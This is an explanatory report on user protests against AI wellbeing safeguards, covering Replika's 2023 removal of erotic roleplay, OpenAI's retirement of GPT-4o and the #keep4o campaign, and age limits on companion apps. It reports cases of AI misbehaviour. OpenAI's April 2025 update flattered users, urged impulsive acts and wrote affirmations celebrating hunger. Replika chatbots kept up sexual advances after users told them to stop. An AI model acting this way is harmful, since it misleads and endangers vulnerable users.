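# User backlash against AI wellbeing safeguards and its effect on company policy

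## What wellbeing safeguards are and which changes set off protest

A *wellbeing safeguard* is a product rule or change meant to protect users' mental health or to prevent unhealthy reliance on an AI system. Companies that run AI chatbots sometimes remove a feature, withdraw a model, pass a distressed user's message to a more cautious system, or bar teenagers from part of the service for these reasons. Since early 2023, users who did not want the protection have organised against several such changes, and some companies have partly given way.

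Many of those users had a *companion app*, a service built for a continuing personal relationship with an AI character. One example is Replika, made by the American company Luka. In March 2023 it had 2 million users, including 250,000 who paid, and a $69.99 annual subscription let them make the chatbot a romantic partner, as Tong (2023) reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* Another is Character.AI, where users talk to a large cast of invented characters. People also form attachments to general assistants. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in May 2025 that people were using it for "deeply personal advice" more than they had a year before. Some assistants let users build a *custom persona*, a character with a fixed personality and way of speaking, which Chinese platforms call an "agent".

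### Why a companion can change overnight

Several systems, all controlled by the company, produce what a user experiences as one character. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a training page for developers, divides a chatbot product into four layers. The model is the trained network that produces the text. The safety system filters what the user types and what the model writes, and suppresses either if it scores too high for, say, sexual content or self-harm. The system message, or system prompt, is a set of written instructions that the company gives the model along with the conversation. The user experience layer consists of the app, its menus and its documentation. The company also sets account rules, which cover who may sign up, at what age, and what gets an account closed.

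These layers interact. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs classifiers, models that monitor live conversations for particular types of harm. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely violation, the company can immediately add instructions to the system prompt, stop the reply, or warn or ban the account holder.

All of this runs on the company's servers, so a companion can change without its user installing or agreeing to anything. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to ChatGPT, contain many examples. In August 2024 OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model and admitted that it did not yet have a good way to describe how the replies differed. In January 2026 it used the system prompt to make the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational. Some changes are mistakes.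 That same month, OpenAI unintentionally cut the thinking time of one GPT-5.2 setting and did not restore it until 4 February.

Replika's users had a similar but more painful experience. Early in February 2023, the Replika of Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, began to rebuff him after a three-year romance. It now answered sexual advances with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with," Tong reported. Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive of Luka, confirmed that the company had added new filters. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* adds that some users saw the filter stop conversations that weren't erotic, and that Luka had also moved Replika from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to a GPT-2 model, partly for better control. A user in that position can see that the personality has changed but has no real way to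 tell whether the company changed the filter, the model or both.

### Four kinds of intervention

*Removing a feature* takes away one thing a product does and leaves the rest running. Luka did this with erotic roleplay. In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba closed the custom personas in their Doubao and Qwen apps but kept the general chatbots. A company can soften a removal by *grandfathering*, or letting existing users keep a feature that new users cannot have. Luka eventually did so, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*.

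*Retiring a model*, which the industry calls "deprecation", means withdrawing the whole model from a product. Everything users liked about the model's manner goes with it, including qualities that nobody at the company designed on purpose. A company may still offer *legacy access*, which lets people continue using an older model after a new one has become the default. OpenAI gives business and university customers this option for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A model can also disappear from an app while outside developers continue to use it in their own software. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, it made no change for developers at that time.

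*Intervening within a conversation* changes what happens to particular messages but leaves the chosen model available. The main example is *safety routing*, which automatically sends a sensitive message to a more cautious model than the one the user chose. OpenAI announced its version on 2 September 2025. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a plan to send messages showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, one that works through the context at length before it answers, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that the switch is temporary and applies to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT will name the active model "when asked". Users who don't ask may only suspect a routed reply from its tone, whereas they notice a missing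 feature or model at once. Reminders to take a break, which ChatGPT shows during long sessions, are a milder intervention of the same kind.

*Sorting users by age* gives different age groups different products. It depends on *age assurance*, any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, from predictions based on behaviour to identity documents. According to Fortune (2025), Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. It launched an age-assurance system at the same time. OpenAI had rolled out age prediction in most markets by January 2026, and in August it added a separate default experience for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, read this as an admission that the company could make the adult product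 safer and chose not to.

Companies can also use age checks to loosen rules. OpenAI planned to let verified adults have erotic conversations, an option widely known as "adult mode". A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the plan had no launch date after repeated delays. This dispute is over a freedom that OpenAI promised but users never received.

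### Sycophancy and the April 2025 rollback

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. It complicates arguments about well-loved models because users may experience warmth in behavior that the company considers a defect. The best-documented case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

The fault arose during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people sometimes use to reward agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*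 (2025) gives the company's early diagnosis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to weaken the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote.

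OpenAI's checks had given mixed results. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on *emotional reliance* (depending on an AI system for emotional support so much that it may harm the user's life or relationships) was not yet part of release testing. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns, which it later called "the wrong call".

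The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then used two of the layers described above to repair the problem. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst behaviour quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The GPT-4o that users later fought to keep was therefore not the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

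The episode gives mixed evidence on how much weight users' wishes should carry. Clicks of approval, added up over many conversations, helped push the model towards flattery, and OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Yet users also complained publicly about the result, and their feedback was among the signals that persuaded OpenAI to act by the Sunday. A company that relies on clicks can therefore draw quite different lessons from one that reads the same users' complaints.

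### Wellbeing, cost and law

Users and reporters often fail to distinguish between three motives for an unwelcome change: protecting wellbeing, saving money or simplifying the product, and complying with the law. The right form of protest depends on the motive. A company acting to protect wellbeing can respond to evidence about harm or to an argument about adult choice. If the motive is cost, users might do better to show that they will pay. If a law requires the change, the company cannot simply reverse it, and complaints belong with the legislator or regulator.

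Product and wellbeing motives can be hard to separate, as with OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 the company made its new GPT-5 model the default and withdrew GPT-4o, which set off the #keep4o campaign to restore it. OpenAI presented the change as an upgrade that "simplifies ChatGPT to a single auto-switching system". But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Users were mostly contesting a product decision, and only partly a safeguard.

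OpenAI's reasons for finally retiring GPT-4o in February 2026 were also product reasons. The company said that newer models now had the qualities people had missed, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out that every extra model needs support, testing, safety monitoring and computing capacity.

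Accounts differ on whether Replika removed erotic roleplay to protect users or to satisfy a regulator. The feature disappeared at about the time Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against Luka on 2 February 2023. The Decoder wrote that a link "seems obvious", since regulators across Europe could have followed Italy. Kuyda told Reuters that neither the order nor investors had played any part and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. She also said the filters had been in preparation long before. The text of the order partly supports her account. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) objected that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, without checking their age, and that its privacy policy did not explain how it used children's data. It temporarily restricted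 the processing of data about users in Italy, but did not tell Luka to remove erotic content there or elsewhere. The order may have hastened the decision, but it did not require it.

Legal risk also differs from a legal requirement. Character.AI attributed its ban on open-ended teenage chat to recent news reports and questions from regulators. Futurism's *Scratch That* observed that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits accusing the company of harming minors, and the law firm Morrison Foerster suggested that the timing pointed to a motive "more pragmatic" than safety. Safety and legal risk could both have been motives, since a company that fears losing a case about harm to children has a financial reason to prevent the harm.

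In China, ByteDance's stated reason for closing custom personas on Doubao almost entirely hid the law behind the change. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company told users on 3 July 2026 that the personas would close on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". National rules on AI services offering "sustained emotional interaction" took effect on 15 July, and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats them as the cause. The rules require platforms to set up anti-addiction systems, verify minors' identities and review content (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). They also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, 2026, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*). None of these rules requires platforms to close custom personas for adults. The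 most likely explanation is that closing them was cheaper than complying. Liu Dingding, an analyst quoted by Ma and Zhang, cited both safety compliance and a wish to spend less on businesses with poor commercial prospects.

### The cases in order of date

| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Luka (Replika) | Removed erotic roleplay | Safety and ethical standards |
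| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI | Began rolling back a GPT-4o update | Sycophantic replies |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 | A simpler product with automatic switching between models |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Introduced safety routing in ChatGPT | More helpful replies in sensitive conversations |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | News reports and regulators' questions about teenagers |
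| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI | Restated its plan for an adult version of ChatGPT, later left without a launch date | For the plan: "treating adults like adults" |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Low use, improved successors, focus on newer models |
| 10 July 2026 | Alibaba (Qwen) | Closed humanlike and user-made custom personas | None reported |
| 15 July 2026 | ByteDance (Doubao) | Closed custom personas | "Product function adjustments" |

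## How losing an AI companion turns into organised protest

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) reports that users mostly complained about accuracy and cost when OpenAI moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By contrast, Replika's changes in 2023 and the withdrawal of GPT-4o in 2025 led to mourning and public protest. In such cases, users grieve because the company suddenly alters or withdraws a character or model they have become attached to. Some also feel that the company forced the change on them. Their grief then becomes a complaint about rights, and people who share it gather under a hashtag and make demands together.

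This sequence is a reconstruction. The evidence for each step comes from different groups of people, much of it from public posts, so it doesn't show individual users moving from attachment to protest.

### Attachment and sudden change

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that people who use AI companions show all four behaviours by which psychologists recognise attachment: staying close to the attachment figure, feeling distress when it is unavailable, turning to it for comfort under stress, and drawing enough security from it to face the rest of life. In one study of 14 Replika users, participants made the chatbot part of daily routines such as lunch or the time before bed, and may have talked to it for hours. In another, users rated their Replika as closer to them than any person except a family member.

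If that is right, attachment theory would predict distress at a sudden change. The distress also depends on whether users think they still have the same companion. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes a survey of Replika users shortly after the company removed erotic roleplay. Users who felt that their chatbot's identity had changed reported more mourning, worse mental health and lower wellbeing. This helps to explain why a filter on one kind of conversation can feel like losing the whole character. The survey shows a correlation, though, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to feel that their chatbot's identity had changed.

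### Grief after an update or a shutdown

De Freitas and his colleagues published a larger analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They treated Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and the launch of GPT-5 as natural experiments, events they could study without having arranged them. As Boles reported in *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), an article in Harvard's own news outlet, the team collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and noted any explicit mention of loss or mental health.

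The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Sadness and anger about loss also increased on both. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

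The size and timing of the shift are hard to explain as ordinary grumbling, but the percentages measure posts rather than people. A controversial update can attract angry newcomers and prompt regulars to post more often, and either would raise the negative share even if most members felt the same as before. Some negative posts on the ChatGPT forum were probably about poor answers, since the forum also serves people who use the product for programming or office work. The mental health figures are percentages of the posts about loss, which come from a much smaller group than all users, and De Freitas told Boles that the method detects language and cannot diagnose anyone. He also said that Reddit users are self-selecting and more likely than average to be heavy users. He expects the average person to react more mildly, though he suspects that the apps' design contributes to the effect, along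 with users' own circumstances.

Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University, studied what happens when a companion disappears altogether. The app Soulmate closed in September 2023. Users learned about it a few days beforehand, and Banks noticed them discussing it on an online forum. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that she obtained ethics approval in about 24 hours and posted a request for participants there. One respondent, whom the article calls Mike, said he felt he was losing "the love of my life", a chatbot named Anne.

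Banks surveyed 60 users of Soulmate. Syracuse University reports that a few were merely disappointed and others were deeply distraught. They had not mistaken the software for a human being, and told Banks, in effect, that their feelings about the connection were real even if the companion was not. This makes their grief harder to explain as a misunderstanding of what they were talking to. The survey can't show how common deep grief was among Soulmate's thousands of users, since people who felt little had less reason to answer a request posted on a fan forum.

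Banks found that users described the loss of their companion as deletion, departure or death. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises how these descriptions were related to whether users saw the companion as a person, an idea, a body of data, a platform or just a function. Users who thought the companion was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only inside Soulmate were more likely to mourn a permanent death.

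*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reached a related conclusion from discussions in AI companion communities: how users understood an ending depended on who or what they thought had caused it, whether they thought the loss was final, and how humanlike they considered the companion. According to the paper, no platform has deliberately designed for the end of these relationships.

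Two terms from research on bereavement describe features of this grief. *Ambiguous loss* is grief without a clear ending, because someone is physically present but psychologically absent, or the reverse. An updated companion fits the first description, since the name and the app remain but the familiar personality has gone. *Disenfranchised grief* is grief that other people do not accept as legitimate. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 14 studies, applies both terms and argues that ridicule or dismissal leaves users more isolated. Banks makes a similar point about people grieving with no support. Many Soulmate users turned to forums where others had lost companions too, and such forums are also convenient places to organise.

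The review cautiously concludes that losing a companion "may be linked" to effects like those of a breakup or disenfranchised grief. It also finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. The review includes only open-access studies, so it leaves out relevant work behind paywalls.

*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, an article on the discontinuation of AI mental health tools, raises the possibility that some distressed users are experiencing something like withdrawal from an addictive behaviour. One sign would be compulsive use that continues despite harm. But the article also says that distress may be an expected response when a service suddenly ends, and may be a consumer protection issue. Both explanations could be true of different users, or even of the same user. Grieving posts alone can't show which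 applies, because people might write much the same thing whether the support they lost was healthy or harmful.

People also express the loss differently depending on their language. Naito compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, immediately after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. More than 90% came from X, and the rest came from Reddit and YouTube. Naito coded a post as attachment if it described the model as something like a person and showed an emotional bond, and excluded technical complaints and passing jokes. Of the Japanese posts, 58 (78%) met this definition, compared with 29 (38%) of the English ones. English speakers were more likely to post insults, criticism of the company, memes and in-jokes.

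Naito attributes the gap between the languages to culture, arguing that people in Japan tend to understand themselves through their relationships, while English speakers tend to see themselves as more independent. That is possible, but the study did not measure anyone's view of the self. Language is also an imperfect guide to where a person lives, and a keyword search may catch different sorts of users in each language. The coding is also less certain than the paper suggests. Naito and an OpenAI model labelled the posts separately and disagreed on 27 of the 150. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but 82% is the share of labels that matched. Kappa corrects for matches expected by chance, and with these categories it would be nearer 0.7. The gap is probably too large for coding errors to explain, but its cause remains uncertain.

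### When users feel forced

Grief alone need not lead anyone to demand a right. Reactance, the urge to resist and restore a freedom that one feels someone has taken away, may explain how grief turns into such a demand. Lai reviews earlier research in which compulsory interface changes produced stress, hostile comments and calls to quit. People adapted more easily when they could opt in and had clear settings. The theory predicts that how a change is made affects the response, so a company might provoke much less anger with the same new model if it left the old one available for a while.

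Lai looked for signs of this in the first days of the #keep4o campaign. She used X's search interface to collect 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 381 accounts, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. That period ran from the first reports of the change to OpenAI's decision to restore the old model as an option. Two researchers read and coded every post.

Relational attachment appeared in about 27% of the posts and "instrumental dependency", meaning reliance on the model as a tool, in about 13%. Around 6% contained both. One creative professional called GPT-4o a partner in their business and described its removal without notice as a huge blow. Others had named their companions, including one user who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

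The 13% probably overstates how many posts were about work. In Lai's codebook, instrumental dependency includes a code for feeling valued and understood by the model, which 143 posts received. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, received the code for productivity and automation. Nearly 59% of the posts received none of the study's ten codes. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79.

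Lai then tested whether complaints about lost choice appeared alongside talk of rights. A computer search scored each post from 0 to 3 by how strongly it described a loss of choice, with the top score for words such as "forced" or "imposed". Separate word lists identified language about rights (choice, consent and a voice in decisions) and relationships (grief, friendship or betrayal).

Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the others, making it 1.85 times as common in the first group (the *risk ratio*). The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.28 to 2.68 and excluded 1, which would mean no difference. Relational language appeared in 19.3% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 13.4% of the others, a ratio of 1.44, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.28 that included 1.

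Lai concludes that losing a choice leads users to frame their complaints as claims about rights, rather than intensifying every kind of emotion. The two intervals overlap heavily, which weakens the evidence for that contrast. The data would also fit a real but smaller increase in relational language.

The strength of the wording turned out to matter a great deal.

| Wording about lost choice | Posts | Posts with rights language | Posts with relational language |
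|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive ("forced", "imposed") | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The 51.6% figure represents 16 of 31 posts, so each post moves it by about three percentage points. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 68%, assuming the posts are independent. If a few users wrote several of them, the real uncertainty is greater. Lai calls the result suggestive, not definitive.

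Those same 31 coercively worded posts also account for the main finding. The published rates imply that about 83 posts mentioned lost choice and about 23 of them used rights language. Without the 31 posts, only about 7 of the remaining 52 used rights language. That is about 13%, slightly below the rate among posts that never mentioned choice. So the study links rights claims to feeling forced, in a small number of posts, and offers little evidence that merely noticing the loss of an option has the same effect.

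The direction of cause is uncertain too. People who already thought of model choice as a right may have picked the word "forced" because it suited their argument. The two measures are also close in meaning, even though Lai kept their word lists separate, because a person who writes that OpenAI forced a model on them is already close to asking for a choice. Reactance is a plausible explanation of the pattern, and one user's comparison of OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" snatching away a plate fits it. But the study measured only the words users wrote, so it can't confirm that they felt reactance.

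### Why protesters stayed

People can respond to a worsening service by leaving it or by staying to complain and press for improvement. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses *exit* and *voice*, and loyalty affects which one a person chooses. According to the research on online platforms that Lai reviews, collective protest becomes more likely when a company decides alone, gives users few ways to be heard, and is hard to leave.

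Customers who dislike GPT-5 can ordinarily try another company's chatbot, but Lai argues that this was barely an option for many #keep4o users, because they believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o on OpenAI's service. They thought that copying its instructions and old conversations to another company's model would produce an imitation. Some also relied on ChatGPT for work or study. If leaving cannot bring the companion back, the only useful option is to press the company that controls it. In Lai's view, this "platform-bound companionship" leads people to experience a change of model as both a bereavement and an injustice, and explains why the posts contain many accusations and few stories of moving elsewhere.

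A sample of #keep4o posts probably misses many people who left, however, because someone who had happily settled in with a competitor had little reason to keep using the hashtag. Other research shows that users do try to move their companions. The studies that Alcívar Ponce and colleagues review describe people exporting chat histories, recording personality traits and writing prompts to recreate a companion on another platform. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examines how people create, maintain and recover companions, drawing on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, a survey of 43 people and interviews. Some users evidently think a companion can be recovered, so Lai's explanation applies best to people who identify the companion with one particular model. Those people are probably over-represented in a campaign to save that model.

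Lai suggests that archives, optional legacy access and ways of carrying parts of a relationship to another model could make it possible again for users to leave. If she is right, a company that lets users take more with them should face less pressure to keep an old model running.

Naito concludes that attachment to a model can make later safety changes politically or commercially difficult. A company may keep an old model longer than it would on technical grounds, even if the model has known safety weaknesses. Naito therefore recommends measuring attachment before and during a model's deployment, giving clear notice of retirement, and briefly running the old and new models side by side. Naito inferred this from two days of angry posts and did not test whether any of these measures reduces a backlash.

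### What #keep4o demanded

Lai's sample ends after nine days. Wu, an independent researcher, followed the campaign for eight months, from August 2025 to March 2026. Activity peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, excluding replies and reposts. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts. Of these posts, 57,419 were clear enough to analyse, and 22,879 of those gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or opposing changes to it. A post could have up to two reasons.

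| Reason | Posts | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 8,403 | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of replies | 7,002 | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 6,691 | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 2,597 | 11.4% |
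| Other | 365 | 1.6% |

Relationships were the most common reason, but well under half of these posts mentioned them. The campaign also attracted people who liked how GPT-4o wrote and people who objected to how OpenAI behaved. Only 2.3% of all the posts Wu analysed were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them, though the lack of an equivalent was a frequent reason for protest. This fits Lai's account of users who saw no alternative worth switching to, but Wu's sample, like Lai's, is biased towards people who stayed.

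Wu separately coded what users wanted done. There were 27,560 posts with at least one specific claim, and many made several.

| Claim | Posts | Share of posts making a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the company accountable for its decisions | 12,748 | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42.1% |
| Stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour | 5,746 | 20.8% |
| Give users control over model choice and changes | 5,463 | 19.8% |
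| Stop stigmatising users and their relationships with AI | 3,563 | 12.9% |
| Recognise the rights and welfare of users, or of AI | 3,371 | 12.2% |
| Provide fair notice, transition periods and replacements | 3,203 | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model or allow independent use | 976 | 3.5% |
| Other | 377 | 1.4% |
| Compensate users or provide another specific remedy | 311 | 1.1% |

A post counted as a demand for accountability only if it asked OpenAI to disclose or explain a major change, respond to users, acknowledge the effects or take responsibility. General anger did not count. More posts demanded accountability than asked for GPT-4o itself, so although the campaign was named after a model, it had become in large part an argument about how a company should make decisions.

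Users gave different reasons for different demands. Only 9% of posts demanding accountability cited trust and relationships, while 38% cited users' rights. Half of the posts demanding user control mentioned rights. Requests for access cited relationships and rights equally, at about 25% each. Restoring an old model would therefore satisfy one large group of complaints but leave another mostly unaddressed.

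Users who complained of stigma objected to being portrayed as addicted or delusional, and to claims that their campaign consisted of spam or fake accounts. Wu recounts that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as roon, wrote on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." Someone already grieving for the model could easily take such remarks as contempt.

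Accountability's lead over access is less certain than the exact totals suggest. Wu coded the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and has not yet tested how reliably it coded claims. So far Wu has reported tests only for the coding of reasons, using five AI models and one human researcher on 200 posts. Agreement between the human and the majority of the models ranged from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons, which is moderate to fairly good. Accountability leads by only 1,135 posts, so the order would reverse if about 9% of the accountability labels were wrong and all the access labels were correct.

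The wider finding is much less sensitive to error, because only 5,132 posts asked for access and nothing else, while 22,428 made some other claim, with or without a request for access. But the posts came from people who chose to use a campaign hashtag, and each account wrote nearly ten on average, so they are good evidence of what the campaign asked for but poor evidence of what ChatGPT's users wanted.

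### How users applied pressure

Petitions were one of the campaign's main tools. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) reports that a Change.org petition begun in 2025 reached 21,900 signatures after the February retirement. Its text called GPT-4o "unique and irreplaceable" regardless of newer models' benchmark results, so OpenAI could not answer it just by citing better test scores. Wu classified 6,262 posts (10.9% of those analysed) as mainly about collective action, which included sharing petitions and keeping the issue visible.

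Users also addressed OpenAI's leaders directly. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 231 went to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and 60 went to OpenAI's account. Many posts combined an appeal with a personal account of how the model had helped with anxiety, loneliness or work. Such testimony shows that a change is hurting people, but it may also be the clearest evidence of the emotional reliance that the company wants to reduce.

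Paying customers also objected to losing their choice of model. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one wrote. Cancelling a subscription is exit, but a user who threatens to cancel, or publicly announces it, is also using voice. The threat is weaker when the user believes that only OpenAI can provide the companion, because leaving would punish the company but also give up any chance of getting the model back.

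Complaints to officials can work against users who want fewer restrictions. Scientific American reports that in January 2025 three American technology ethics organisations complained about Replika to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleging deceptive advertising and manipulative design.

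## Removing a feature: Replika and erotic roleplay in 2023

People began having romantic conversations with Replika around 2018, according to Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive at the time. The Decoder reports that Luka considered restricting these conversations then, years before it did so, but dropped the idea when users said they helped with loneliness and sadness. Scripts supplied most of the app's emotional dialogue in its early days, but by early 2023 a generative model wrote 80 to 90% of it. Kuyda said Luka could not see how to leave that model unfiltered and also make it "really safe for everyone".

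### How Luka sold intimacy

Luka also made money from these conversations, since erotic roleplay was part of the app's paid tier. The news site Vice described advertisements that portrayed users as lonely and implied that they could find sexual fulfilment by paying for roleplay or "spicy selfies" (revealing pictures of the chatbot's avatar). Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company embraced sexual content once it realised this could bring in subscriptions.

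Kuyda disputed that Luka had lured anyone with promises of sex. She told Tong that the company had advertised "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures during a short experiment, and that she didn't consider them sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. On 3 February 2023, a Reddit user claiming to be Kuyda wrote that the advertisements had stopped and that the test had been "unfortunate". Futurism quoted the company as saying, "We don't offer sexual interactions and will never do". Users responded by collecting the advertisements as proof.

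People who bought a subscription after seeing those advertisements could reasonably think erotic roleplay was part of what they had paid for, even if Kuyda is right that Luka built Replika as a friend and that customers found the erotic uses on their own.

Other users had the opposite complaint. As early as 2021, some reported that their Replikas had become sexually aggressive and would not stop when asked, according to Motherboard, Vice's technology section. Reviewers who used the free version, or who had told the app they were underage, described the same behaviour. Vice's *'My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me'* (2023) brought these complaints to wider attention in January. One man said his Replika had tried to roleplay a rape scene after he told it to stop. Luka therefore had a safety problem before any regulator intervened, partly because users could not reliably make the chatbot stop its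 sexual advances.

### The Italian order and the unannounced filter

Italy's Garante based its urgent order of 2 February partly on press reports of tests that showed risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It also found that the chatbot kept giving unsuitable replies after users explicitly said they were underage. The two main app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service barred under-13s and let older teenagers use it with a parent's permission.

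The Garante's objections went beyond missing age checks. Luka promoted Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, and the authority thought an app acting on people's moods could increase the risk to vulnerable users. It also reasoned that children cannot make a contract for such a service under Italian law, so Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for processing their data.

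The order took effect immediately and gave Luka 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. Luka blocked the app and website throughout Italy, so users there lost the whole service because of a legal order. Users elsewhere kept Replika but lost erotic roleplay, which was the company's decision. Kuyda told Tong she wanted the limit to be "PG-13 romance", a reference to the American film rating for material that may be unsuitable for children under 13.

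Luka did not announce the new limit. Soon after news of the order, users found that their Replikas changed the subject or seemed not to remember them. The Reddit account attributed to Kuyda mentioned "additional safety measures and filters" but did not explain what they blocked. A Facebook group administrator claimed Luka had said that erotic roleplay was "dead". Then some of it seemed to come back. When Vice's reporters tested the app on a Tuesday, it mostly deflected sexual requests, but the next day it suggested a make-out session. Vice quoted an open letter to Luka complaining that users were left "speculating in the dark".

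Some users were badly distressed. Andrew McCarroll, who had started using Replika while his wife was ill, told Tong that it felt as if Luka had "lobotomized" his companion. Others told PC Gamer that ordinary conversation had got worse too. While Luka stayed silent on the subject, the moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. Vice also reported that some subscribers had obtained refunds.

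Kuyda said the filters had been in preparation long before the Italian order, which makes this silence harder to excuse. If the company had planned the change, rather than reacting overnight to a regulator, it could have told users what would happen and when, and prepared its own crisis resources.

### What Luka restored in March

On 24 March, about seven weeks after the order, Kuyda announced a partial reversal on Facebook and Reddit. She acknowledged that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" and said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Only users who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could return to the January conversational models through the app's settings.

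Travis Butterworth, the Denver leatherworker whose Replika was called Lily Rose, switched back at about three the next morning and found that she was immediately sexual again. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023), which carried the Reuters report, also reports that Kuyda said that Saturday that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. This figure is a poor measure of demand, because the option was only about a day old and many eligible users may not have heard of it.

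Kuyda then described the same option differently to the news site Insider. Mann, in *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'*, quoted her as saying that Luka was bringing back "version history" for older accounts and would "continue to not support any erotic content". On 30 March, Insider corrected its article, which had reported that Replika had restored erotic roleplay.

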